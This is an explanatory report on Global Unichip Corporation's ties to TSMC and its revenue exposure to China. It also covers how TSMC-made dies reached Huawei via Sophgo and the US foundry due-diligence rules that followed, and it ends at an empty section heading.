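# Global Unichip Corporation and export controls on TSMC-made AI chips

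## What Global Unichip does and how much of its business is in China

Global Unichip Corporation (GUC, 創意電子) is a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for other firms and has them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), its largest shareholder. The industry calls such firms design service houses. GUC is based in the Hsinchu Science Park, and its shares trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. Its main product is the ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for one customer or one task rather than for general sale.

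GUC is of interest to people who study AI policy because of TSMC, the world's largest foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so TSMC has to know who it is really manufacturing for. That is harder when a firm places an order on someone else's behalf. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC-made silicon had reached Huawei, the sanctioned Chinese technology group, through the Chinese firm Sophgo. There appears to be no public accusation that GUC was involved. GUC is worth studying because its ordinary, lawful business is the kind of intermediary work that the controls have to deal with, and because it publishes its accounts.

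The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps the Entity List of organisations that may not receive specified goods or technology without a US licence. Huawei is on the list, as TechRepublic's *TSMC* notes.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence even if it never passes through the United States. TechRepublic reports that TSMC worries somebody will sell a chip it made with US-developed tools to a listed firm.

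### How a custom chip gets made

The work starts when a company that wants a chip for a certain job, such as running a trained AI model cheaply, writes a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. That company is the chip designer, in the sense that it owns the design and decides where the chips go. Its own engineers may write the complete logic, or it may bring little more than requirements and leave the rest of the design to a design service house. GUC offers the second arrangement as "spec-in". Many of its customers are not chip companies. In its audited accounts for 2021, GUC attributed two thirds of its revenue to system houses, which build equipment, and the rest to fabless firms, which design chips but own no factory.

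The next stage, physical design, turns the logic into a layout and is the core of a design service house's work. Engineers decide where the transistors will sit and how the wires between them will run, and they check that signals arrive on time and that the chip will not overheat. For standard jobs, such as exchanging data with memory, they use ready-made blocks of circuitry known as IP (for intellectual property). The stage ends with the tape-out, when the finished layout is sent off to be made into masks, the stencils the foundry uses to print the circuit.

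The foundry, TSMC, then builds up the circuit on silicon wafers, layer by layer. Each wafer is cut into many pieces of silicon called dies. A small first batch comes back for testing, and volume production follows if the prototypes work.

A bare die still needs a package. Packaging an AI accelerator is complex because the processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a layer that wires them together. TSMC sells one such arrangement under the name CoWoS. TSMC can do the packaging itself, or an outside packaging company (an OSAT) can assemble, package and test the chip. The design service house also works on this stage. *Global UniChip Corp*, TSMC's profile of its affiliate, lists interposer and package design, test engineering and supply chain management among GUC's services.

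The last step is delivering the finished chips to the chip designer, which GUC does itself on many of its contracts.

### TSMC as shareholder and only foundry

GUC was founded in 1998, and TSMC became its largest shareholder in 2003. GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders' Meeting Handbook* (2026) lists TSMC's stake as 46,687,859 shares, the same number GUC reported for the end of 2021. GUC's *Year 2026 Annual General Shareholders' Meeting Resolution* (2026) gives 134,011,911 shares outstanding, so TSMC owns 34.8% of the company. Because about a fifth of the shares were not represented at the May 2026 meeting, TSMC's stake made up nearly 44% of those that were represented.

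Shareholders elected nine directors at that meeting, four of whom represent TSMC. Wendell Huang is TSMC's chief financial officer, and L.C. Lu is a TSMC vice president of research and development. The ballot listed the other two, Sean Tai and Lie-Szu Juang, as GUC's president and vice chairman, and both had previously worked at TSMC. One of the five independent directors, Kenneth Kin, used to run TSMC's worldwide sales, so a majority of the board has worked for TSMC.

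For accounting purposes, GUC is an associate of TSMC, not a subsidiary. In its 2021 accounts, GUC describes TSMC as an investor with "significant influence" that uses the equity method, so TSMC records its share of GUC's profit but does not add GUC's sales to its own.

GUC is tied to TSMC more closely by business than by shareholding. TSMC states in its profile that it is GUC's sole foundry supplier, and in 2021 TSMC and its North American subsidiary accounted for about 98% of GUC's purchases by value. If TSMC refuses to make a design, GUC has no other foundry to send it to, so any screening that TSMC applies to its own orders also applies to GUC's. GUC is small, with just over 800 staff worldwide, according to a company leaflet.

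### Design fees and turnkey supply

GUC earns money in two ways. Customers pay it design fees, recorded in its accounts as non-recurring engineering (NRE), for the one-off work of taking a chip from specification to working prototype. Later, GUC earns turnkey income by arranging the chip's manufacture, packaging and testing and selling the finished chips to the customer. This income recurs for as long as the chip sells.

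GUC (2024) reported sales of NT$1.84 billion (New Taiwan dollars) for November 2024. Turnkey supply brought in NT$1.22 billion (66%), design fees NT$0.62 billion (34%), and other items a few million. For October 2026, GUC (2026) reported NT$8.43 billion, more than four and a half times as much, with 82% from turnkey supply and 18% from design fees and IP. Sales for the first ten months of 2026 reached NT$52.5 billion, double the same period of 2025 and already far more than the NT$34.1 billion for all of 2025, which had been a record.

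Turnkey supply brings in more revenue than GUC's other work, but at a lower margin. GUC's gross margin fell from 32.4% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025, which the company attributed to a larger share of turnkey work. Revenue grew 36% in 2025, but net profit grew only 9%. In 2026, higher volume has made up for the lower margin. Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings summary* gives net income of NT$5.5 billion for the first nine months, up 110%, on revenue up 103%.

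Design fees also come before chip sales. In 2020 GUC took NT$1.19 billion in design fees for chips on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and sold no 7-nanometre chips. In 2021 it sold NT$1.41 billion worth. A design house's monthly revenue therefore depends heavily on which projects have reached volume production. Yu (2026), in *AI server tracker*, found that all of Taiwan's ASIC design-service suppliers had grown year over year in August 2026 but were at sharply different stages of this cycle. With turnkey at 82%, GUC is clearly in the volume-production stage.

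Turnkey supply matters for export controls because GUC orders the wafers from TSMC in its own name and later sells the packaged chips to the customer. A customer that pays only for design can buy wafers directly from the foundry, which then has an account with the company that owns the chip. GUC's turnkey purchases are reflected in its balance sheet. At the end of 2025 it held NT$10.1 billion of inventory, up from NT$2.8 billion a year earlier, and had prepaid another NT$2.1 billion for purchases. Its auditor, Deloitte, treated sales of goods to specific customers as the key matter of the 2025 audit and checked shipping documents to confirm that control of the goods had passed from GUC to the buyer.

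On a turnkey job, GUC is TSMC's customer of record for another company's chip. TSMC can still ask GUC who the chip designer is, it receives the full layout of the chip it will make, and its own people sit on GUC's board. But the contract, delivery address and payments are handled between GUC and the designer, so TSMC has to get that information second-hand. GUC may know its own customer well and still have little idea who buys from that customer.

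TSMC wrote in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips, which hampers its efforts to prevent diversion by business partners and third parties (Taipei Times, 2025). The statement came months after the Huawei discovery and covered all of TSMC's business, without singling out GUC. It deserves some skepticism because TSMC was under legal pressure when it described the limits of what it could know. Still, it is hard to dispute that TSMC's visibility is limited, and each additional firm between the foundry and the user limits it a little more.

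### Work on AI chips

GUC has steadily shifted its technical work towards the parts that AI accelerators need. An accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data, so the circuits that connect the processor to its memory and one die to another are valuable. GUC designs these circuits and licenses them as IP.

GUC taped out an interface for HBM4, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, on TSMC's 3-nanometre process in early 2025. The interface, which is for use with CoWoS packaging, was working in silicon by the first quarter of 2026. A faster version for HBM4E, on the 2-nanometre process, followed in September 2026.

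GUC designs links between dies to UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard that lets dies from different designers work together in one package. It taped out its newest UCIe design, UCIe 64G, on the 3-nanometre process in December 2025, but does not expect to prove it in silicon until the first quarter of 2027. GUC also has its own interface, GLink-3D, for stacked dies. In the summer of 2025 it taped out a customised version for a "key customer" that was putting a 3-nanometre die on a 5-nanometre one.

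GUC rarely names the firms it works for, so its accelerator projects are hard to list with confidence. It has confirmed one by exhibiting Jotunn8, an AI inference processor from the French start-up VSORA, at TSMC's European technology symposium in May 2026. Google is a less certain case. In its 2025 business report, GUC praised the efficiency of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, and added that it had "benefited from this wave" by helping customers with CoWoS and physical design. GUC did not say there that it works on the TPU, so the passage does not confirm Google as an accelerator customer.

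AI's share of GUC's growth is also less clear than the company's tone suggests. Sales of cloud products rose 83% in 2025, but GUC describes that category as covering AI servers, high-performance computing chips and cryptocurrencies. Cryptocurrency-mining chips are also custom silicon, but they have nothing to do with AI.

Demand from cloud companies for their own chips has led to speculation about alliances. In *MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch*, Chen (2026) reported talk in June 2026 of a partnership between GUC and MediaTek, the Taiwanese chip designer best known for its phone processors. A partnership would have brought a much larger company into TSMC's group of custom-chip partners, but it is unclear whether anything came of the talk.

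### China's share of revenue

In 2008 China accounted for 6% of GUC's revenue and North America for 73%. By 2021 China was the largest market by a wide margin. The figures below for 2020 and 2021 come from the audited accounts. The later figures are secondhand, with Chinese revenue for 2022 and 2023 taken from TradingView, a market-data site, and total revenue for 2022 from Stock Analysis' *Global Unichip Income Statement* (2026). Each share is Chinese revenue divided by total revenue.

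| Year | Total revenue (NT$ billion) | From China (NT$ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.57 | 3.05 | 22% |
| 2021 | 15.11 | 5.55 | 37% |
| 2022 | 24.04 | 8.26 | 34% |
| 2023 | 26.24 | 8.11 | 31% |
| 2024 | 25.04 | no figure | unknown |
| 2025 | 34.14 | no figure | unknown |
| 2026 (January to October) | 52.53 | no figure | unknown |

GUC's Chinese revenue rose by NT$2.5 billion in 2021 while its total revenue rose by only NT$1.5 billion, so its sales to the rest of the world fell by about 9%. The United States, its largest market in 2020 with 30% of revenue, dropped to 22%.

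GUC does not break down its revenue by both region and product type, but its 2021 accounts can be used to estimate roughly how much of its Chinese revenue came from AI chips. Revenue from AI and machine-learning chips was NT$2.62 billion worldwide that year, while revenue from China was NT$5.55 billion. Even if every AI chip had gone to China, more than half of the Chinese revenue would have come from other products, such as consumer electronics or networking chips. The share from other products was presumably higher. More than a third of GUC's total revenue in 2021 came from processes of 40 nanometres and above, which are many generations behind the leading edge.

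GUC assigns revenue mainly by the country of the sales region, so its China figure can include revenue from chips that later leave the country and omit revenue from chips that later enter it.

GUC depends on China for some of its labour as well as some of its customers. It owns two subsidiaries on the mainland, in Nanjing and Shanghai, which do consulting, design and technical support. In 2021 the parent company recorded NT$637 million in costs from its dealings with the Nanjing office, more than from its American and Japanese subsidiaries combined. Most of that sum was classed as manufacturing overhead rather than selling or administrative expenses, which suggests that Nanjing was doing a substantial amount of engineering for the group.

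The available sources don't give China's share of GUC's revenue after 2023. GUC's monthly releases divide sales into turnkey and design fees, not by country, and its business report for 2025 gives growth only by end market: cloud up 83%, automotive up 225%, consumer electronics down 12%. China's share has probably fallen, because GUC's total revenue has grown. If Chinese revenue had stayed at its 2023 level of NT$8.11 billion, it would have been 24% of the total in 2025 and about 15% in the first ten months of 2026. For China to have kept its 31% share in 2025, sales there would have had to grow to about NT$10.6 billion while the US was tightening its rules. That is possible, particularly if the automotive customers are Chinese, but GUC has published no evidence of it.

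There is some direct evidence of a shift towards American customers. Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the 23% rise in revenue in early 2025 to turnkey supply and US demand. There is less evidence of a shift towards Europe. VSORA is a European customer with an advanced product, but one start-up is little evidence of where revenue comes from, and Europe made up only 6% of sales in 2021.

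GUC's management has said little about export controls. It told shareholders in 2026 that the company faced "rapidly changing export control measures and tariff policies", and that it would comply with the relevant regulations and apply rigorous review procedures to serve customers lawfully. In that statement, GUC did not mention China or explain what the review procedures are, who carries them out or whether it has ever turned a customer away.

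## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei, and who is held responsible

GUC's promise of rigorous review resembles one that TSMC made in October 2024, just after The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC replied that it had a "robust and comprehensive" system for monitoring its exports. A few days later, news broke that Huawei's most advanced AI chip contained a die made by TSMC.

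### The die in the Ascend 910B

TSMC legally manufactured Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI chip until 2020, when tighter US rules cut Huawei off from foundries that use American tools. Huawei then released a successor, the Ascend 910B, and most observers believed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making it. As late as March 2025, TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC via Shell Companies* (2025) still called the 910B "domestically produced", even though it reported that TSMC had made the dies.

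TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they work and who made them, found the TSMC die inside a 910B in 2024. It told TSMC before publishing the finding. TSMC then notified the Commerce Department a couple of weeks before the story became public on 22 October, according to an unnamed source cited in The Japan Times (2024).

Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a slightly different version, in which TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Both versions could be true. TSMC would deserve more credit if its own staff had spotted the order than if it had learned of the problem from an outside laboratory, but Li's article also says TechInsights made the discovery.

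Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) pointed out that if Huawei was still using TSMC-made dies in its best product, China was probably struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own.

### Sophgo's order, denial and listing

The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, according to sources cited in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer tied to Bitmain, the largest designer of Bitcoin-mining chips, through Bitmain's co-founder and chair, Micree Zhan. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI-capable chips to China more generally.

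In a statement quoted by DatacenterDynamics, Sophgo said that the US investigation had nothing to do with it and that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". This is hard to reconcile with the match between the dies, especially since denying an indirect relationship rules out the most innocent explanation, that Sophgo sold the dies to someone who resold them. The public accounts don't explain how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

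The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, and at least half of the 16 use the Sophgo or Sophon name. Suppliers can still apply for a licence to deal with them, but BIS's default is to refuse.

BIS worded the notice more cautiously than most later descriptions of the case. It gave the same reasons for listing all 16 companies: they helped develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not state that Sophgo had passed dies to Huawei, and a listing doesn't require proof of that. A committee drawn from several government departments can add a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company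 acts or might act against US interests.

Politicians have described Sophgo more bluntly. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, called it Huawei's "front company" in a letter to BIS (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote of an "intermediary shell entity" in her own letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Those labels may well be right about the orders, but they are a bit misleading about the company, which had subsidiaries in several Chinese cities and, according to BIS, customers in public security.

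TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had also analysed the Ascend 910C, a newer chip that joins two of the logic dies in one package. By October it had found that the critical parts came from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied, in a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and had not been made more recently. This is plausible, since Huawei had a large stock of dies. The 910C teardown is therefore evidence about the size and use of that stock, but weak evidence of any new leak.

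### How many dies Huawei got

TSMC hasn't published the number of dies it made for Sophgo, so the estimates come from outside.

The lowest estimate of the number of dies, more than two million, comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its report, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, attributes the figure to unnamed government officials, who believed that Huawei had all of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave a figure of nearly three million in April 2025. A week later, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a figure of 2.9 million, along with an estimate that Sophgo had bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers.

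| Estimate | Dies | Basis | Most 910C chips possible, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, quoted by Tom's Hardware | more than 2 million | unnamed government officials | just over 1 million |
| Heim, in Claims Journal | nearly 3 million | chips matching Sophgo's design; no method given | just under 1.5 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's own model of the data-centre market | 1.45 million |

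These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The officials gave two million as a minimum, although later accounts often leave out their words "more than". Heim and SemiAnalysis nearly agree, but they published within days of each other and neither fully explained a method, so it isn't clear that their estimates are independent.

The last column divides the number of dies by two because each 910C needs two. Huawei didn't put every die into a 910C, however. Patel and colleagues estimated that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs. Some packages also fail during assembly. CSIS's figure of two million dies would make a million 910Cs if none failed, but Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* gives about 750,000 finished chips, which implies that a quarter are lost. At the same loss rate,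 2.9 million dies would make about 1.1 million 910Cs.

The $500 million figure and the estimate of 2.9 million dies are roughly consistent. Each logic die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of them. TSMC would therefore have needed at least 36,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, and $500 million would work out at no more than about $14,000 a wafer. Some dies on each wafer are always defective, so TSMC would have needed more wafers and the price of each would have been lower. That is a believable price for the 7-nanometre process, but two million good dies at a lower yield would also fit $500 million, so this calculation can't show which estimate is right.

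Either number is large compared with Huawei's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Making those chips would take roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. SMIC made some of them, but SemiAnalysis thought Huawei's output would have been much lower without the "die bank" of TSMC-made dies. SemiAnalysis expected the bank to run out by about the middle of 2026. Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has much smaller logic dies, at about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield, since the 950 depends much more heavily on Chinese manufacturing.

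### The investigation and the reported $1 billion penalty

In an April 2025 story carried by Claims Journal, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. They said the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. SemiAnalysis estimated Sophgo's orders at $500 million, and twice that is $1 billion. The reported figure may therefore be little more than the legal maximum based on that estimate, rather than an amount anyone had decided to demand.

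Earlier cases show that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can set fines well below the maximum. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, a bit over a quarter of their value. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials paid $252 million for sending $126 million worth of equipment to SMIC through South Korea without a licence, which BIS noted was the most the law allowed. On $500 million of wafers, the fine would be about $136 million at the Seagate ratio and $1 billion at the Applied Materials ratio.

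No public record shows that TSMC has been fined or is being fined, though some writers have treated the penalty as a fact. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and Notebookcheck later wrote that it "got fined". BIS normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. Reuters found in April 2025 that no public action had been taken. The law firm Fenwick described the Applied Materials penalty as the second-highest in BIS history, which would have been impossible if TSMC had already paid $1 billion.

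Statements from Congress have been inconsistent about whether TSMC has been penalized. In a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but the only source he cited was the Reuters report from April. By August 2026 he was again calling the penalty "potential". In its annual report for 2025, TSMC told shareholders it was still answering the authorities' requests for information and documents, and the only material legal proceeding it disclosed was a patent dispute. No charge, settlement or fine appears to have become public since then.

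Reuters could not establish how the Trump administration meant to proceed with the case, which has been politically awkward from the start. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told senators at his nomination hearing in February 2025 that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". A few days later, at the White House, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States. There is no public evidence that the investment explains the lack of a fine, and export-control investigations often take years.

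### Was TSMC at fault?

TSMC has a reasonable defence. Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products, and even Moolenaar, who wants stricter enforcement, accepts that Chinese companies could at that time "simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says Huawei used shell companies to "trick" TSMC. TSMC argues in its annual report that many controls depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry may be unable to verify for itself. Once it knew about the die, it told the US and Taiwanese authorities and cut off Sophgo. It had stopped supplying Huawei directly in September 2020. Taiwan's economics minister at the time, Kuo Jyh-huei, also defended the company as law-abiding, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics minister defends TSMC amid Huawei-linked fine report* (2025).

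Heim argued that the chip was evidently designed for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, particularly given the risk of diversion to a firm like Huawei. US rules already barred TSMC from making certain advanced chips for Chinese customers without a licence. If this chip was one of them, TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo had told the truth about who the chips were for.

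Critics also think somebody should have noticed the connection to Huawei. TSMC had manufactured the original Ascend 910, the 910B's predecessor, so it had once held that chip's layout. Then a Chinese customer with no record of selling AI chips on that scale ordered millions of very large 7-nanometre dies. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the 910 and 910B layouts are, which is difficult for outsiders to judge because TechInsights sells its detailed analysis to subscribers. A foundry also has good commercial reasons to keep one customer's designs away from staff who work on another's. However, the size of the die and the size of the order were visible without comparing layouts.

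On balance, the deception explains why TSMC didn't know it was supplying Huawei, but does much less to explain why TSMC thought it could make this chip for Sophgo. For that, Sophgo would also have had to mislead TSMC about the chip's performance, and what it told TSMC about that isn't public. Being deceived might not protect TSMC from a fine. TSMC warns in its annual report that it could be found in violation if it exported a customer's product without the required authorisation and the product turned out to be controlled.

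The US government shares some of the blame. Warren described the episode as a breach in US export controls, and BIS introduced new rules for foundries on the day it announced the Sophgo listing. It probably would not have needed them if the old rules had made a foundry's duties clear.

### Other suspected front customers

PowerAir was one of the two Singapore companies on the January 2025 list. Earlier that month, press reports said TSMC had stopped doing business with it after a customer review. BIS listed PowerAir for the same collective reasons as Sophgo and published no separate account of what it had bought or for whom, so the public case against it is thin. Moolenaar wrote in 2026 that TSMC had "cut ties with other firms over similar concerns", without naming them.

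SemiAnalysis suspects that the practice continued. In April 2025 its analysts mentioned a rumour, which they couldn't verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company. By September they believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have networking chips made at TSMC, and that it had also got a data-centre processor made on TSMC's more advanced 5-nanometre process. If they are right, the screening that failed with Sophgo was still failing a year later. But they named no intermediary, and their claim is much less well supported than the 910B finding, for which a laboratory examined the die itself.

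### Alchip, Phytium and the design service houses

Sophgo, a chip designer, ordered silicon in its own name. Alchip, a Taiwanese design service house that competes with GUC, was affected by export controls while working openly on another company's chip.

Alchip's customer was Phytium, a Chinese designer of processors for servers and supercomputers, and TSMC made the chips. In April 2021 BIS put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, citing their work for China's military modernisation. Phytium had provided about 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020. Alchip halted shipments to Phytium, and its share price fell steeply. Alchip has since shifted its business from China towards North American customers.

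Alchip's work for Phytium was known without anyone taking a chip apart, so once BIS listed Phytium, both Alchip and TSMC knew which orders to stop. Sophgo was not on any list when it placed its orders, so there was no such signal. A list of forbidden customers works reasonably well when a design service house is honest about its client, but poorly when the client lies about who will get the chips. Alchip's experience also shows how much a design service house can lose when a client is listed, even if it has hidden nothing. GUC's exposure to China in 2021 was about as large, though spread over an unknown number of customers.

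Among design service houses, Faraday, another Taiwanese firm, comes closest to the Huawei case in public reporting, but the reports about it concern memory rather than Sophgo's dies. Patel and colleagues alleged in April 2025 that Faraday was buying Samsung's HBM through a distributor, having it packaged with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, and shipping the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. They acknowledged that the shipments were technically allowed, since the ban covered HBM sold on its own. In September they wrote that they believed the trade had stopped.

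No public source appears to connect GUC, Alchip or any other design service house to Sophgo's orders. BIS did not list GUC with Sophgo, and neither Moolenaar nor Warren mentioned GUC in their letters about the case. Published accounts describe Sophgo as a chip designer that ordered directly from TSMC, and such a company doesn't need a design service house to buy its wafers.

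## What US rules now require of foundries and design houses

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send China any logic chip above certain performance thresholds, including chips that foreign foundries make with American technology. BIS classifies the most powerful of these chips as 3A090.a. The foundry mostly has to rely on what the customer says about a chip's performance, and it gets that information second-hand when the order is placed through GUC.

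### The warning sign of October 2023

In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries. To help foundries, it also added "red flags", circumstances that oblige an exporter to look into an order before going ahead. Red Flag 19 applied when a foundry was making a chip for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS considered it highly likely that such a product needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance. The foundry had to find out who would use the chip, where and for what. If doubts remained, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

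For an order placed through GUC, TSMC would have asked GUC those questions, and GUC would have asked its client. Red Flag 19 gave TSMC no reason to ask if the product had fewer than 50 billion transistors or had no HBM.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained why the red flag was inadequate in its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are powerful enough to need a licence, and the red flag offered no guidance on them. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and pay an outside packaging company to build it into a more powerful chip. Even when the foundry did the packaging, its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from that file anyway.

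BIS concluded that controls should rest on facts a foundry can verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. This is a sensible response to customers who lie, but it is crude because many harmless chips use the same processes as AI accelerators.

### The halt of November 2024

Before BIS had written the new rule, the Commerce Department responded to the discovery of the die in Huawei's chip by sending TSMC a letter. From 11 November 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on processes of 7 nanometres and below. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without publishing a rule.

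The letter to TSMC also affected GUC, because TSMC is its only foundry. If GUC was handling a 7-nanometre AI chip for a Chinese client that month, TSMC stopped supplying the wafers. GUC doesn't appear to have made a public statement about the halt, so it is unclear whether it lost any orders.

The halt still depended on what a chip was for. TSMC had to stop making AI accelerators but could continue making 7-nanometre networking chips, so someone had to determine each chip's purpose.

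### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS published the rule on 16 January 2025 and gave companies until 31 January to comply. It covers logic chips made on the "16/14 nanometer node" or anything more advanced, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one of these chips, BIS presumes it belongs under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The exporter must treat the chip as an advanced AI chip unless the exporter can rebut that presumption.

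BIS wrote that a foundry can't do this by relying only on "the attestation of the end user or other party". On a turnkey job, GUC is one of those other parties. Its assurance that a client's chip is harmless may still be useful to TSMC, but TSMC can no longer rely on it alone.

There were originally three ways to lift the presumption. The first applies if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer meets the criteria for "authorised" status. The other two require an attestation that the finished package has few enough transistors. TSMC can attest to this if it packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's group D:5, which includes China). Alternatively, a packaging company on a BIS list can package the chip and attest to the count.

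The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, and a chip below it qualifies whether or not its package contains HBM. HBM matters only for the higher limits BIS planned for later years. A package without HBM can have up to 35 billion transistors if exported in 2027, and up to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't mention 2028, presumably by oversight. HBM is also subject to separate controls.

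Companies calculate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. A designer can't get under the limit by filling part of the silicon sparsely. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process is usually said to fit about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so the 30-billion limit corresponds to roughly 330 square millimetres of silicon. At that density, the 665-square-millimetre die in Huawei's chip would count as about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

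GUC arranges packaging for its turnkey orders but can't make the attestation for them, because it isn't on BIS's list of 24 approved packaging companies. The list includes TSMC and the Taiwanese firms ASE and Powertech. To overcome the presumption by transistor count, GUC has to use a company on that list.

Whether a chip that remains under the presumption needs a licence depends on where it is going and who it is for. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS also issued in January 2025, included a worldwide licence requirement that would have made the presumption matter almost everywhere, but BIS never enforced that requirement. The older requirement for Chinese companies stayed in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it applies to advanced chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate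 parent in China, even when the delivery address is in another country. A Chinese client of GUC therefore can't avoid it by having the chips sent to a subsidiary in Taiwan.

### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's initial list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. MediaTek and Realtek were the only Taiwanese firms on it. GUC and Alchip were not on that list or on a copy from June 2025, and neither appears to have announced its addition since then. BIS left out most of the world's chip companies, so being absent doesn't reflect badly on GUC or Alchip. The list did include Broadcom and Marvell, which design custom chips for other firms as well as selling their own, so designing chips for others doesn't disqualify a company.

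A company applies to join the list by emailing BIS details of its ownership and record-keeping. A committee from several government departments looks at the company's compliance record, its relationships with other firms and its ability to prevent diversion, and may want to inspect its premises. Companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, can't apply. A company that BIS turns down faces no new licence requirement and can try again, so GUC would risk little by applying, though there is no public sign that it has.

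BIS intended authorised status to cover other trustworthy designers while it worked through the applications. To qualify, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of countries, mostly US allies, and neither it nor its ultimate parent can be based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information for BIS. GUC seems to meet the geographical conditions, since its companies in mainland China are subsidiaries, not parents.

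The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally allowed designers to hold authorized IC designer status until 13 April 2026 without applying for approval. Less than a week before that date, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS said it wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications, and it estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

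After the deadline, a designer has authorised status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out that the 180 days run from the date of the application. If GUC applied on 31 December 2026 and BIS took more than 180 days to decide, GUC would lose the status at the end of June 2027. It's a little unclear whether companies that apply later also get 180 days. The 2025 text seems to allow it, but the 2026 notice requires applications to reach BIS by 31 December.

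### The vetting form and quarterly reports

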